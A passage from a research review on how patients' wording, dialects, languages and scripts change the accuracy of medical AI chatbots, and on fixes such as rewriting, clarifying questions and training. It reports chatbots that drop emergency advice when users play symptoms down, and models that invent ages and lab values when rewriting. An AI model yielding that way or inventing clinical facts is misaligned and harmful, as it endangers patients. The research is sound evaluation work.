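An easy first step would be to swap the test materials. Singh and colleagues have released their retellings, so anyone with access to the leading models could test them on the same 3,000 texts. A large drop in accuracy would show that these models are vulnerable too. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because leading models get nearly every MedQA question right and may have seen many of the originals in training. The 12 small models could also be tested on the hospital cases. If their accuracy didn't drop there, the texts would be the main cause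 of their loss on the retellings.

A full answer needs new, unpublished cases that leading models often get wrong, perhaps 30% of the time in clinical wording. The experimenter shouldn't select them by testing the same models on the clinical version, since that would favour cases the models got wrong by chance in that wording. The experimenter could instead use other models to estimate difficulty, as Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) did in *MedRoundsQA*. They ran four models six times on each case and combined the length of the reasoning, the disagreement between answers and the models' confidence into a difficulty score. The resulting labels (easy, medium or hard) matched the majority view of doctors in 88.9% of the cases checked.

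Each case would then need several versions that add one feature at a time:

| Version | What is new in it |
|---|---|
| Clinical wording, third person | Nothing, this is the baseline |
| Clinical wording, first person | The patient is the narrator |
| Everyday words, first person | Vocabulary and sentence structure |
| Everyday words with worries, family and work | The story around the symptoms |

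Accuracy should drop at the third version if vocabulary is the problem, and at the fourth if distraction is. The same process should produce all four versions at the same temperature, and a fifth version with neutral filler as long as the story would show whether length matters. Doctors would check every version for lost or added facts and changes in urgency. Ideally, real patients would retell some cases in their own words, because a model's imitation of a poor or traditional patient may be a caricature.

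Doctors would first decide which diagnosis and level of urgency count as correct. Both leading and small models would then answer every version several times. If only the small models lose accuracy, model strength is the explanation. If the leading models also lose accuracy on hard cases but not on easy ones, Xia's result was mostly due to a ceiling effect.

The number of cases matters as well. If a change of voice switches one answer in ten between right and wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap with 1,000 cases extends about

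1.96 × √(0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 2 percentage points

either side. With 400 cases, it would extend 3.1 points either side, which is already wider than a 3-point margin. (The formula assumes one answer per case and a small gap. Averaging repeated answers narrows the interval somewhat.)

### Reading level, formality and expert language

Rahman and Lybarger found that models had more trouble with complex language than with simple language. For their test, SPQA, they had GPT-4o rewrite each of 350 questions posted on the AskDocs forum in eight styles. Four styles imitate reading levels from elementary school to graduate school, and the others are formal, informal, layperson and medical expert. Ten open models answered all the versions, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the doctor's original reply.

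With the original posts, the best model from each of four families scored between 56 and 62 out of 100 for correctness. Their scores fell by 2 to 5 points with elementary-school wording, 2 to 4 points with a layperson's wording, and 5 to 11 points with an expert's. Completeness scores followed a similar pattern. Across all ten models, formal and specialised styles lowered scores more than simple and informal ones did.

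This may not contradict the July study, in which clinical wording gave the best results, because the baselines are different. In SPQA, the baseline is a real person's post, and all eight rewritten styles scored lower than it for nearly every model and measure. Since both simpler and more technical wording made the answers worse, rewriting itself is a likely cause. In Rahman and Lybarger's printed example, the elementary-school version cuts the post about the mother's reattached foot from 364 words to 96, and says only that she "hurt her foot and leg". The doctor's reply, which serves as the answer key, responds to the longer post.

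Reviewers judged that 86.7% of 120 sampled rewrites fully preserved the original question's meaning and another 12.5% partly preserved it. The paper's figure of over 99% combines both groups. A rewrite that only partly preserved the meaning may have lost the detail the doctor's advice depended on.

The grading also raises doubts. GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of medical students at 0.36, and the students' scores correlated with each other at only 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The answer key came from forum doctors writing for laypeople, so an answer in technical language may also have matched it less closely even when it was medically right. SPQA is decent evidence that these models' scores depend on how a question is written, but weak evidence that experts actually get worse medical advice than laypeople.

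### Dialects

Most evidence on dialect comes from general knowledge and reasoning tests rather than medical cases. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered questions more accurately in Standard American English than in African American English, though the difference was slight on one question set. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that accuracy was substantially lower in Arabic dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Telling the models which dialect a question was in did not reliably improve accuracy.

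Differences between dialects can be much smaller. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared a prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic with a less prestigious one by changing single grammatical features. Models were usually more accurate with the prestigious variety, but often only slightly. A whole message in dialect contains many such features, so the combined effect may be larger.

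For medical cases, the best evidence on leading models comes from Xia's dialect register, which caused no clear loss of accuracy. But the English version was not in any particular dialect, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would handle a patient who writes in African American English or Scots.

### Other languages and scripts

Speaking another language is a larger change, and the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the language. On the multiple-choice and logic questions in *HealMed*, the 14 models lost an average of 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese compared with English, and about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. The loss was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The three models with medical training still lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points in the languages with less digital text.

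Two experts had checked each translation in that test. When the researchers used the uncorrected machine translations instead, accuracy in Zulu shifted by an average of 5.8 points, up for some sets of questions and down for others. A test that relies on machine translation alone could therefore show a gap of several points caused by the translations rather than the model.

In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) found small differences in performance even between English and French. Two doctors scored answers to 180 cases on an 18-point scale for reasoning and diagnosis. Four of the five models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English. The doctors wrote the cases in French and then translated them, so poor French can't explain the result. Most of the difference was in the reasoning, and only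 Llama 3.1 405B was measurably worse at the final diagnosis in French.

The fifth model, OpenAI's o3, showed no overall difference, with a median score of 18 out of 18 in both languages. This looks only partly like another ceiling effect, because the doctors gave o3 full marks for the final diagnosis in 85.8% of ratings in English and 86.4% in French, which left room for it to do worse in French. The result makes it somewhat more plausible that stronger models really are less affected by wording.

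A model can also lose far more answers than its accuracy suggests. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gave Mistral Small 3.2, an open model of 24 billion parameters, the same medical exam questions in both languages. It got 57.8% right in English and 50.8% in Arabic, a gap of 7 points. But of the questions it got right in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic. That is

57.8% × 29.6% ≈ 17%

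of all questions. About 10% must therefore have gone the other way, from wrong in English to right in Arabic.

The researchers then replaced the model's internal numbers for an Arabic question with those for the English version, one processing layer at a time. Doing this at a middle layer recovered more than 80% of the performance the model had lost in Arabic. Much of the medical knowledge was apparently in the model but went unused when the question was in Arabic. On four Arabic exam sets, three proprietary models averaged between 77% and 80%, compared with 55.5% for Mistral Small.

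Answers can correctly differ between languages, though, because guidelines vary between countries. An Indian patient who asks in Hindi which fish to eat during pregnancy needs advice about fish sold in India. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should be the same in every language or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Tests benefit from separating questions with the same answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those that depend on local guidelines. Language alone doesn't reliably show which guideline applies, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid or Buenos Aires.

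The script can matter even when the language stays the same. Many people in India type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models label each of 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. About four-fifths of the Hindi messages used Latin letters. It is one of the few studies of real patients' wording with urgency as the outcome.

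The table shows the average results for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

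The models recognised emergencies about equally often in both scripts. They more often labelled messages in Latin letters too vague, even routine questions such as what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. For a mother with a real emergency, "too vague" is much safer than "not an emergency" if the service asks her a question within a minute, but it may be just as bad if her message waits in a queue.

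Different people had written the messages in the two scripts, so their problems could have differed too. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 HealthBench prompts into each language in both scripts. Even with the same content, a combined score for correct labels was 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was about 3 points. These models are older than the ones Xia tested, and none of Xia's six registers changed the script, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

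## What changes when the person and the system talk?

In a conversation, wording affects which facts the person gives, what the system asks next, and how the person understands the answer. An error at any of these points can lead to the wrong action, even if the model would easily have solved the case from a complete description.

### A case of suspected food poisoning

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the patient's side of a conversation that can go wrong at all three points. The patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", then adds that it started last night and that they are thirsty and tired. The patient first mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped "shot" in the third message. In the last message, the patient reports strange breathing, belly pain and a plan to go to sleep. By then, a clinician would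 suspect diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can follow missed insulin.

A patient with diabetes who thinks they ate something bad has no obvious reason to mention insulin, so the most important fact is missing from their opening message.

The system could still ask for it. In July 2026, the researchers sent these messages to three models chosen to resemble what people get in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three replied to the first message with home-care advice for vomiting and a list of warning signs. One asked no questions, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. When a different patient opened with "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions. Chest pain is more alarming than vomiting however the patient words it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But the vomiting patient's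 guess of food poisoning probably helped steer the models toward a harmless cause.

The order of information in an answer affects what the patient takes away. The consumer version of ChatGPT answered the same opening message with advice on fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and asked about major medical conditions at the end. A patient who felt too ill to read to the end would miss that question and leave with the advice to sip water and eat toast.

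Misunderstandings can also arise later in a conversation. In another case, a 60-year-old man with pain in his upper abdomen wrote "im foing to drink and sleep". He meant alcohol, but the OpenAI model responded as if he meant water and said small sips were a good idea.

Once the vomiting patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models identified the danger. Their medical knowledge was sufficient, but they might never have received the detail they needed to apply it. The study ran each of its four cases only once per model and set of instructions, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often.

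A calculation with invented numbers shows why more medical knowledge would help so little here. Suppose 40% of people mention the decisive fact unprompted, and the system's questions bring it out in half of the others. The model then has the fact in

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%

of conversations. If it gives the right advice in 95% of these, and 60% of people follow that advice, then

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 40%

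of people get the right advice and act on it. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would add less than 2 percentage points. Asking questions that bring out the fact in 90% of the remaining conversations, instead of half, would add about 14.

When a system answers before it has the facts, a larger share of its mistakes may also be underestimates of urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked at the mistakes that six leading models made on single messages in patients' wording. When messages included objective data such as test results, the models overestimated urgency 76 times and underestimated it 34 times. When messages contained only symptoms, the models overestimated urgency 94 times and underestimated it 103 times. The two groups contained different cases, so the missing data may not fully explain the difference.

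### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on people using these models is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. The ten scenarios included a headache after a night out and a new mother's exhaustion, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever method they normally would. A panel of doctors had already decided on the right course of action, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

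When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action about 45% of the time. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

The often-quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5% applies only to naming the condition. The models alone chose the right action, the decision that matters most for safety, in just 56.3% of cases. Adding a person lowered that figure by roughly 11 points, so most of the errors would have occurred anyway.

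Participants often gave the models too little information for a diagnosis, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. The models often named a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer. The commentary also reports that slight changes in wording or emphasis frequently led to very different advice. This fits the experiments on paraphrase but is weaker evidence, because the participants wrote their own messages. Two similar messages may have contained different facts, and some of the differences in advice may be run-to-run variation.

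The participants were also reading about an illness they didn't have. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), another study with online participants, notes that the stakes in such scenarios are lower and emotional responses may be weaker. Someone who has the headache can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened or too ill to type much.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of 2026. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That is plausible, but a triage test without human users can't show whether people now get more out of a better model.

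### When the system leads the conversation

People with symptoms of their own get better results when the system asks questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model well behind the current best. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. Two covered the standard questions doctors learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

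Clinicians checked the results for 517 participants who had also received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included that diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% when the chatbot chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The four versions that asked for more information were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

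The benefit of asking may be even larger, because the researchers excluded from the evaluation conversations with too little information for any diagnosis. Such conversations were probably more common when the user led.

These results look much better than those of Bean and colleagues, but the two studies measured success differently. Breda and colleagues counted a success if the right diagnosis was on the chatbot's list, while Bean and colleagues required the participant to name it. Someone can receive a list with the right diagnosis in second place and still believe the first. The Fitbit study also didn't vary how people wrote, so it shows that the system's questions matter, but not that good questions cancel out the effect of wording.

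### Does the patient's style change the advice?

Xia suggests that earlier studies reported register effects because they studied conversations. The main one is Omar and colleagues (2026), *Impact of patient communication style on agentic AI-generated clinical advice in e-medicine*, in the American Journal of Medicine. According to Xia, they compared relatively few registers and found that a patient's style changed both the system's advice and its follow-up questions.

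If that is right, the study is direct evidence that wording affects the system's questions. But Xia's account contains no figures and no example of an exchange. The word "agentic" in the title means that the system carries out several steps by itself, but it could do that by searching records or consulting other programs, without asking the patient anything. Anyone relying on this explanation would need to check in the original paper whether the patient's answers depended on the system's questions. Xia also points out that the study did not separate a changed diagnosis from the same diagnosis in different words. Xia's own experiment contained no conversations, so it can't show that conversations are the cause either.

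Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulated patient with separate settings for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style, so that the style can change while the illness stays the same. Four language models judged urgency for five types of patient across 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. Communication style significantly altered some of the results. Such differences can arise because different facts emerged in the conversation or because the model interpreted the same facts differently, and a manufacturer would need to know which, because the remedies differ.

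Patients also respond to advice, and their response can change it. Yun and colleagues found that for most models the effect of framing grew as the conversation continued. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous version of this in three WhatsApp health chatbots that serve users in India, South Africa and Kenya. An AI model played the users in more than 5,000 conversational turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but often backed down when the user played the symptoms down. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. Another agreed that it could be normal for a baby to move less at 32 weeks of pregnancy, after the user remarked that babies sleep a lot.

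This happened with ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. Mittal and colleagues state that the simulated users added no new clinical information, but that isn't quite true of every example. One pregnant user dismissed her vaginal bleeding because it had followed intercourse, which a clinician would want to know even though it doesn't make the bleeding safe to ignore. The researchers designed the users to push back, so the results don't show how often real users talk a chatbot out of good advice. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, which is behind the simulation method and benefits if simulation finds problems.

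Relatives and friends can have a similar effect. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

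### Scripts, simulated patients and actors

Real patients are hard to use in tests because a tester can't ask someone with chest pain to describe it again in a different style, so researchers use three kinds of stand-in.

| Stand-in | What it can show about wording | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted patient | How the system responds to the same facts in different words | Whether the system's questions would have brought out the facts |
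| AI-simulated patient | Whether a change of style alters the questions, the facts that emerge and the advice | What ill people leave out, misread or do afterwards |
| Trained actor | How a person understands and answers the questions | How patients who haven't studied the case would describe it |

A scripted patient sends fixed messages in a fixed order, so every system faces the same wording. But the patient also reveals the facts on schedule, even if the system never asks. To see how much this matters, Hua and colleagues repeated the vomiting case with an AI model as the patient, which gave information only in answer to questions. The diabetes came up in only one of six conversations before a pre-set message mentioned the skipped insulin. In three of the six, the system had been instructed to ask questions before giving advice, and the diabetes came up in none of those. In a second case,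 about a sore calf that could have been a blood clot, the patient's recent long car journey came up in all six conversations.

#### The case for simulated patients

An AI-simulated patient can answer whatever the system asks, at any hour and in many languages. It can play someone with ketoacidosis without putting anyone in danger. The tester can also repeat the same case and change only the patient's communication style, which is impossible with a real patient.

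Tests need many conversations because the effects of wording are often small. Suppose a system gives the right advice in 70% of conversations in one style and 60% in another. With 100 independent conversations in each style, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±13 points, so the test could easily miss the difference. With 2,000 in each, the interval is about ±3 points. Few testers could pay for 4,000 conversations with people, but a simulator can produce them quickly.

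Simulated patients can also stick to the facts of a case. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, reports that its simulated patients rarely contradicted the case record. However, its score measures only whether the patient's statements agree with the record. A simulated patient who volunteers everything at once would score well, although few real patients do that.

The main weakness of simulated patients is that they are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI simulators on the same non-medical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones.

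Medical simulators have similar problems. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, experts who reviewed simulated Malay-speaking patients found that some gave unusually complete answers and used too many formal medical terms. For diabetes medicine, the experts suggested the everyday phrase "ubat kencing manis", literally "sweet urine medicine". A test of wording with such patients would be too easy, because the system would not have to ask for the facts or understand how people normally express them.

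Testers can program some difficulty into simulated users. Mittal and colleagues specified pushback and local vocabulary, and had local experts compare the simulated users with samples of real conversations. *VeriSim* (2026) adds disturbances to simulated patients' communication, which lowered the accuracy of an older medical model, Meditron-70B, from 78.4% to 62.8%. But the size of the drop depends on how much disturbance the tester adds, so it doesn't predict the loss with real patients unless that amount is realistic.

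It is hard to tell whether a simulated patient is realistic. Fifteen people who tried to tell the simulated conversations of Matos and colleagues from real ones were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. That is an impressive result for the individual conversations, but a set of conversations can be unrealistic even if each one looks real, for example if every patient answers every question and none gives up halfway. Experts don't always agree on realism either. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulated patients in 41 dialogues, and their agreement was 0.06, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only definite judgements within each physician's area of confidence. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test for mental health chatbots, raises the further difficulty that clinicians may compare the conversations with therapy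 sessions, although people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

Comparing outcomes is more informative. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients instead of their participants, and found that the results did not predict how people failed. A tester could run the same cases with simulated patients and with a few hundred people, then compare how often each group mentions the decisive fact, answers the system's questions and chooses the right action. If 60% of simulated patients but only 45% of people choose correctly, the simulated patients make the test too easy, even if their messages look natural.

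#### Trained actors

Medical schools have long used actors to play patients. An actor can misunderstand a question, lose patience or skim a long answer, so actors are better than scripts for studying how people respond. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* describes how they are also expensive, since someone has to recruit, train, schedule and pay them. So a manufacturer that submits an actor study to a regulator will probably have far fewer conversations than a simulation could provide.

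*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses actors' dialogue as a practical substitute for real patients' conversations, which are hard to obtain because of privacy rules. Actors aren't a perfect standard for realism, because they have learned the case from a prepared scenario and know which details belong to it. The patient with the "sugar problem" doesn't know that the skipped injection matters. An actor who does know may mention it too readily, or hold it back too carefully until the system asks. A tester can reduce this problem by giving the actor the patient's beliefs as well as the symptoms, and leaving out the diagnosis.

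## Can a system be made less sensitive to wording?

Developers can change a system's instructions, process the patient's message before the model answers it, have the system ask questions, or train the model on varied wording. Each of these changes the product. Patients and clinicians use a model together with its instructions, the documents it searches and the screen they type into, so a test has to cover the whole combination.

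Changing even one line of a system's instructions can affect its answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. The most stable of them, SlideChat, changed a quarter of its answers when the researchers varied only the sentence that sets up the question. A one-line persona changed the accuracy of another system, Qwen3-VL, by more than chance would explain. If a hospital edits the instructions of a product it has bought, the manufacturer's test results may no longer apply.

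### Instructions, forms and rewriting

Singh and colleagues measured how much accuracy small models lost when patients told their own stories, then tried several ways to recover it. The comparison covers 11 of their 12 models because OpenBioLLM could not carry out some of the steps.

In the simplest methods, the model either reasoned step by step before answering or was told to ignore the patient's language style, health literacy and cultural framing. In the other methods, the model first rewrote the patient's account, then answered from the new text without seeing the original. In one version, it filled in a fixed form with fields such as age, symptoms, medications and test results. In another, it wrote a short clinical vignette in the third person. The gap in the table is the accuracy with the clinical voice minus the average accuracy with the two patients' voices.

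| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | All voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 61.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 7.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 53.1% | 4.9 |
| Fixed form with reasoning and tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 50.8% | 4.0 |
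| Rewriting as a vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 4.7 |

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. A model that picked among the four options at random would have no gap but would be right only a quarter of the time. Telling the model to ignore the voice narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy with the clinical voice, and accuracy with the patient voice barely improved. The fixed form halved the gap, but in 1,000 cases told by patients it would give about 485 wrong answers, compared with 453 for answering directly and 414 for rewriting. Rewriting closed about as much of the gap as the fixed form and was 7.1 points more accurate overall.

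The form probably did worse because it lost more information. An AI judge found that the form kept 72% to 73% of the clinical facts in the patients' accounts, while the rewrites kept 81% to 84%. The form had no field for remedies or exposures, and its instructions required the model to remove references to home remedies. A herbal medicine can interact with a prescribed drug, so the form could delete an important fact. A form that kept more of this information might work better.

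Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest overall accuracy but left most of the gap in place. For patients' voices alone, it did as well as rewriting, so a developer who mainly wants more patients to get a right answer would have no clear reason to prefer rewriting. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two but did not test this.

Rewriting also changes many individual answers. For every 1,000 answers to patients' accounts, it turned roughly 110 from correct to wrong, about a fifth of those that had been correct, and roughly 150 from wrong to correct. In the dementia case with the "phantoms or spirits", it raised the number of models that chose the right diagnosis from 2 to 8 of 11, but only from 2 to 5 when the same patient was under financial strain.

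Part of the gain came from the test's design. The answering step always received the exam's original closing question, which many of the patients' accounts lacked. Where both patients' versions contained the original question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases. Real patients don't supply an examiner's question, so 3.3 points may be closer to what a product could achieve.

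#### Invented details

The models often added information when rewriting, although they were instructed not to. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, the model gave a numerical age that wasn't in the account, and this age was typically about eight years off. An error of that size could put a patient on the wrong side of the age limit in the Ottawa headache rule.

The models also invented vital signs, laboratory values or doses in 29% of the rewrites for the voice under financial strain, 19% for the voice of family and tradition, and 8% for the clinical voice. The rate ranged from 5% of patients' rewrites for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B.

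In a sample checked by an AI judge, each clinically relevant addition was associated with a 1-point lower chance of a correct answer, and the rewrites of patients' messages contained about three additions on average. If the additions caused the errors, they lowered accuracy by about 3 points, nearly as much as patients gained from rewriting. Software could block any number that doesn't appear in the original message, but it would have more trouble catching an invented phrase like "no known drug allergies", which is the kind the models tended to add.

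Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original account visible to the clinician. That works for a hospital tool, but an app for patients has no clinician to compare the two texts.

All of these results come from small models. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 37.9 points with rewriting, mostly because it failed to produce usable answers. The leading models in Xia's study lost almost no accuracy when the register changed, so rewriting could hardly improve their accuracy on such cases and might introduce errors. They may also make up less, but this comparison doesn't include them.

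### Asking for what the patient left out

Rewriting a question can't recover a fact the patient never mentioned. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?" This question leaves out the person's medical history and current medicines, so the system has to ask for them.

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, describe a method for choosing the question. The model lists possible diagnoses with a probability *p* for each, and the software measures its uncertainty as

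H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Four equally likely diagnoses give an uncertainty of 2 bits. A question whose answer rules out two of them reduces this to 1 bit, while a question that patients with any of the four would answer the same way leaves it at 2. The software picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. It also treats related diagnoses as partly the same, so separating pneumonia from a heart attack counts for more than separating two kinds of pneumonia.

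In one example, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. A model that chose its own questions asked mostly about the heart and lungs and diagnosed a heart problem. With the new method, it also asked about vomiting and alcohol, and reached the correct diagnosis of acute pancreatitis.

The researchers tested the method on 469 cases with Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated patient. When they hid all categories of clinical information, from symptoms to scans, the method was 26.9 points more accurate than answering immediately and 5.7 points more accurate than letting the model choose its own questions. About 21 points of the gain therefore came from asking questions at all.

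In 170 cases where only the imaging results were missing, the model gained about 1 point with its own questions and 23.7 points with the selected questions. But the simulated patient could look up the scan in the record, which a person at home usually can't do. The method also used roughly nine questions per case when everything was hidden, and many real users never send a second message.

Simply telling a model to ask questions lowered its diagnostic accuracy in MediQ, an earlier test cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Systems can also mishandle the answers. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) studies software that drafts records from clinic conversations and asks for clarification. On a test of extracting medical orders, clarification recovered 13 points when the orders had been worded for patients, but this is an upper bound because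 the software could ask unlimited questions. On real data, 1,834 of 21,309 clarifications (9%) made the draft worse. In 40% of these, the software rewrote the draft although the answer contained nothing new.

### Training on several wordings

Training can produce large gains when the task is narrow. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model to grade eye diseases from written notes. One version was trained on each case in standard wording only, and the other was trained on the same cases plus one paraphrase of each.

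| Wording of the test notes | Trained on standard wording | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrase by the AI model that wrote the training notes | 83.0% | 99.5% |
| Paraphrase by a different AI model | 78.1% | 97.4% |

Here the gap closed because accuracy on the paraphrases rose. The last row is the most useful because it shows that the benefit extended to a writer whose notes were not used in training. But AI models wrote all the notes, and fixed rules determined the grades. Real clinicians' notes may differ more from the training notes than one AI model's paraphrases differ from another's.

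Developers can also train a model directly for consistency, but consistency alone is a bad target. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B on pairs of equivalent X-ray questions. Their first attempt penalised only differences between the model's answers to the two wordings. The model learned to say "Yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent and no better than guessing. They then minimised the sum

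total penalty = inconsistency + wrong answers.

With 500 training pairs, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change that could be due to chance. On Spanish X-rays not included in the training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose slightly.

How much of the model is retrained also matters. In the PSF-Med study, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared a version of MedGemma-4B with adjustments in all 34 layers of its language model against one with adjustments in only five. The fully adjusted version changed its answers least often when questions about American X-rays were reworded, at 3.3% compared with 4.2% for the five-layer version. But on Spanish X-rays it got only 40.0% of answers right, while the five-layer version got 82.1% and the original model 59.0%. A developer who tested only for changed answers on American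 X-rays would have chosen the version that was much less accurate on Spanish ones.

### Repairing a component inside the model

The same study traced some of MedGemma-4B's flips to the component described earlier, which responded to formal wording and pushed the model towards "no". The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cancelling the change in this feature reversed an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference between "yes" and "no" in the 158 flips.

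They then tried switching the feature off for every question. A second repair left the model unchanged and reworded each question to fit the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The flip rates below are the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changed the answer.

| Repair | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
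| Question template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

With the feature switched off, the model gave the same answer with a grey image slightly less often than before, so the change did not make it ignore the image. Switching off a random feature had no effect, which suggests that this one contributes to the problem.

The template should have worked much better. If the software converts two wordings into the same sentence, a model without random sampling has to give the same answer to both. The remaining flips therefore suggest that the software often failed to do this for a question and its paraphrase. It recognised only 14 findings and their common synonyms.

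It is also unclear what the feature represents. The PSF-Med study describes it as a response to formality and reports low activity for "Does this show X?" In their later training study, Sadanandan and Behzadan report high activity for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and none for the more formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" They conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about absence. But in their example, it was inactive for "Is there pleural effusion?" and highly active for "Is pleural fluid present?", which both ask about presence. The repair reduces flips, but nobody can yet use this explanation to predict which new wordings will cause them.

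### Catching wrong answers instead

A developer could also accept some sensitivity to wording and add a detector that flags answers likely to be wrong. In a September 2026 study, Mishra and colleagues tested whether such detectors still work when the wording changes. Their detectors were simple classifiers that used a model's internal numbers to score whether a proposed answer was correct. The team trained the detectors on MedQA questions in textbook wording, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

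The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Wording | Example | Correct answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 77.5% |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 72.8% |
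| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 69.6% |
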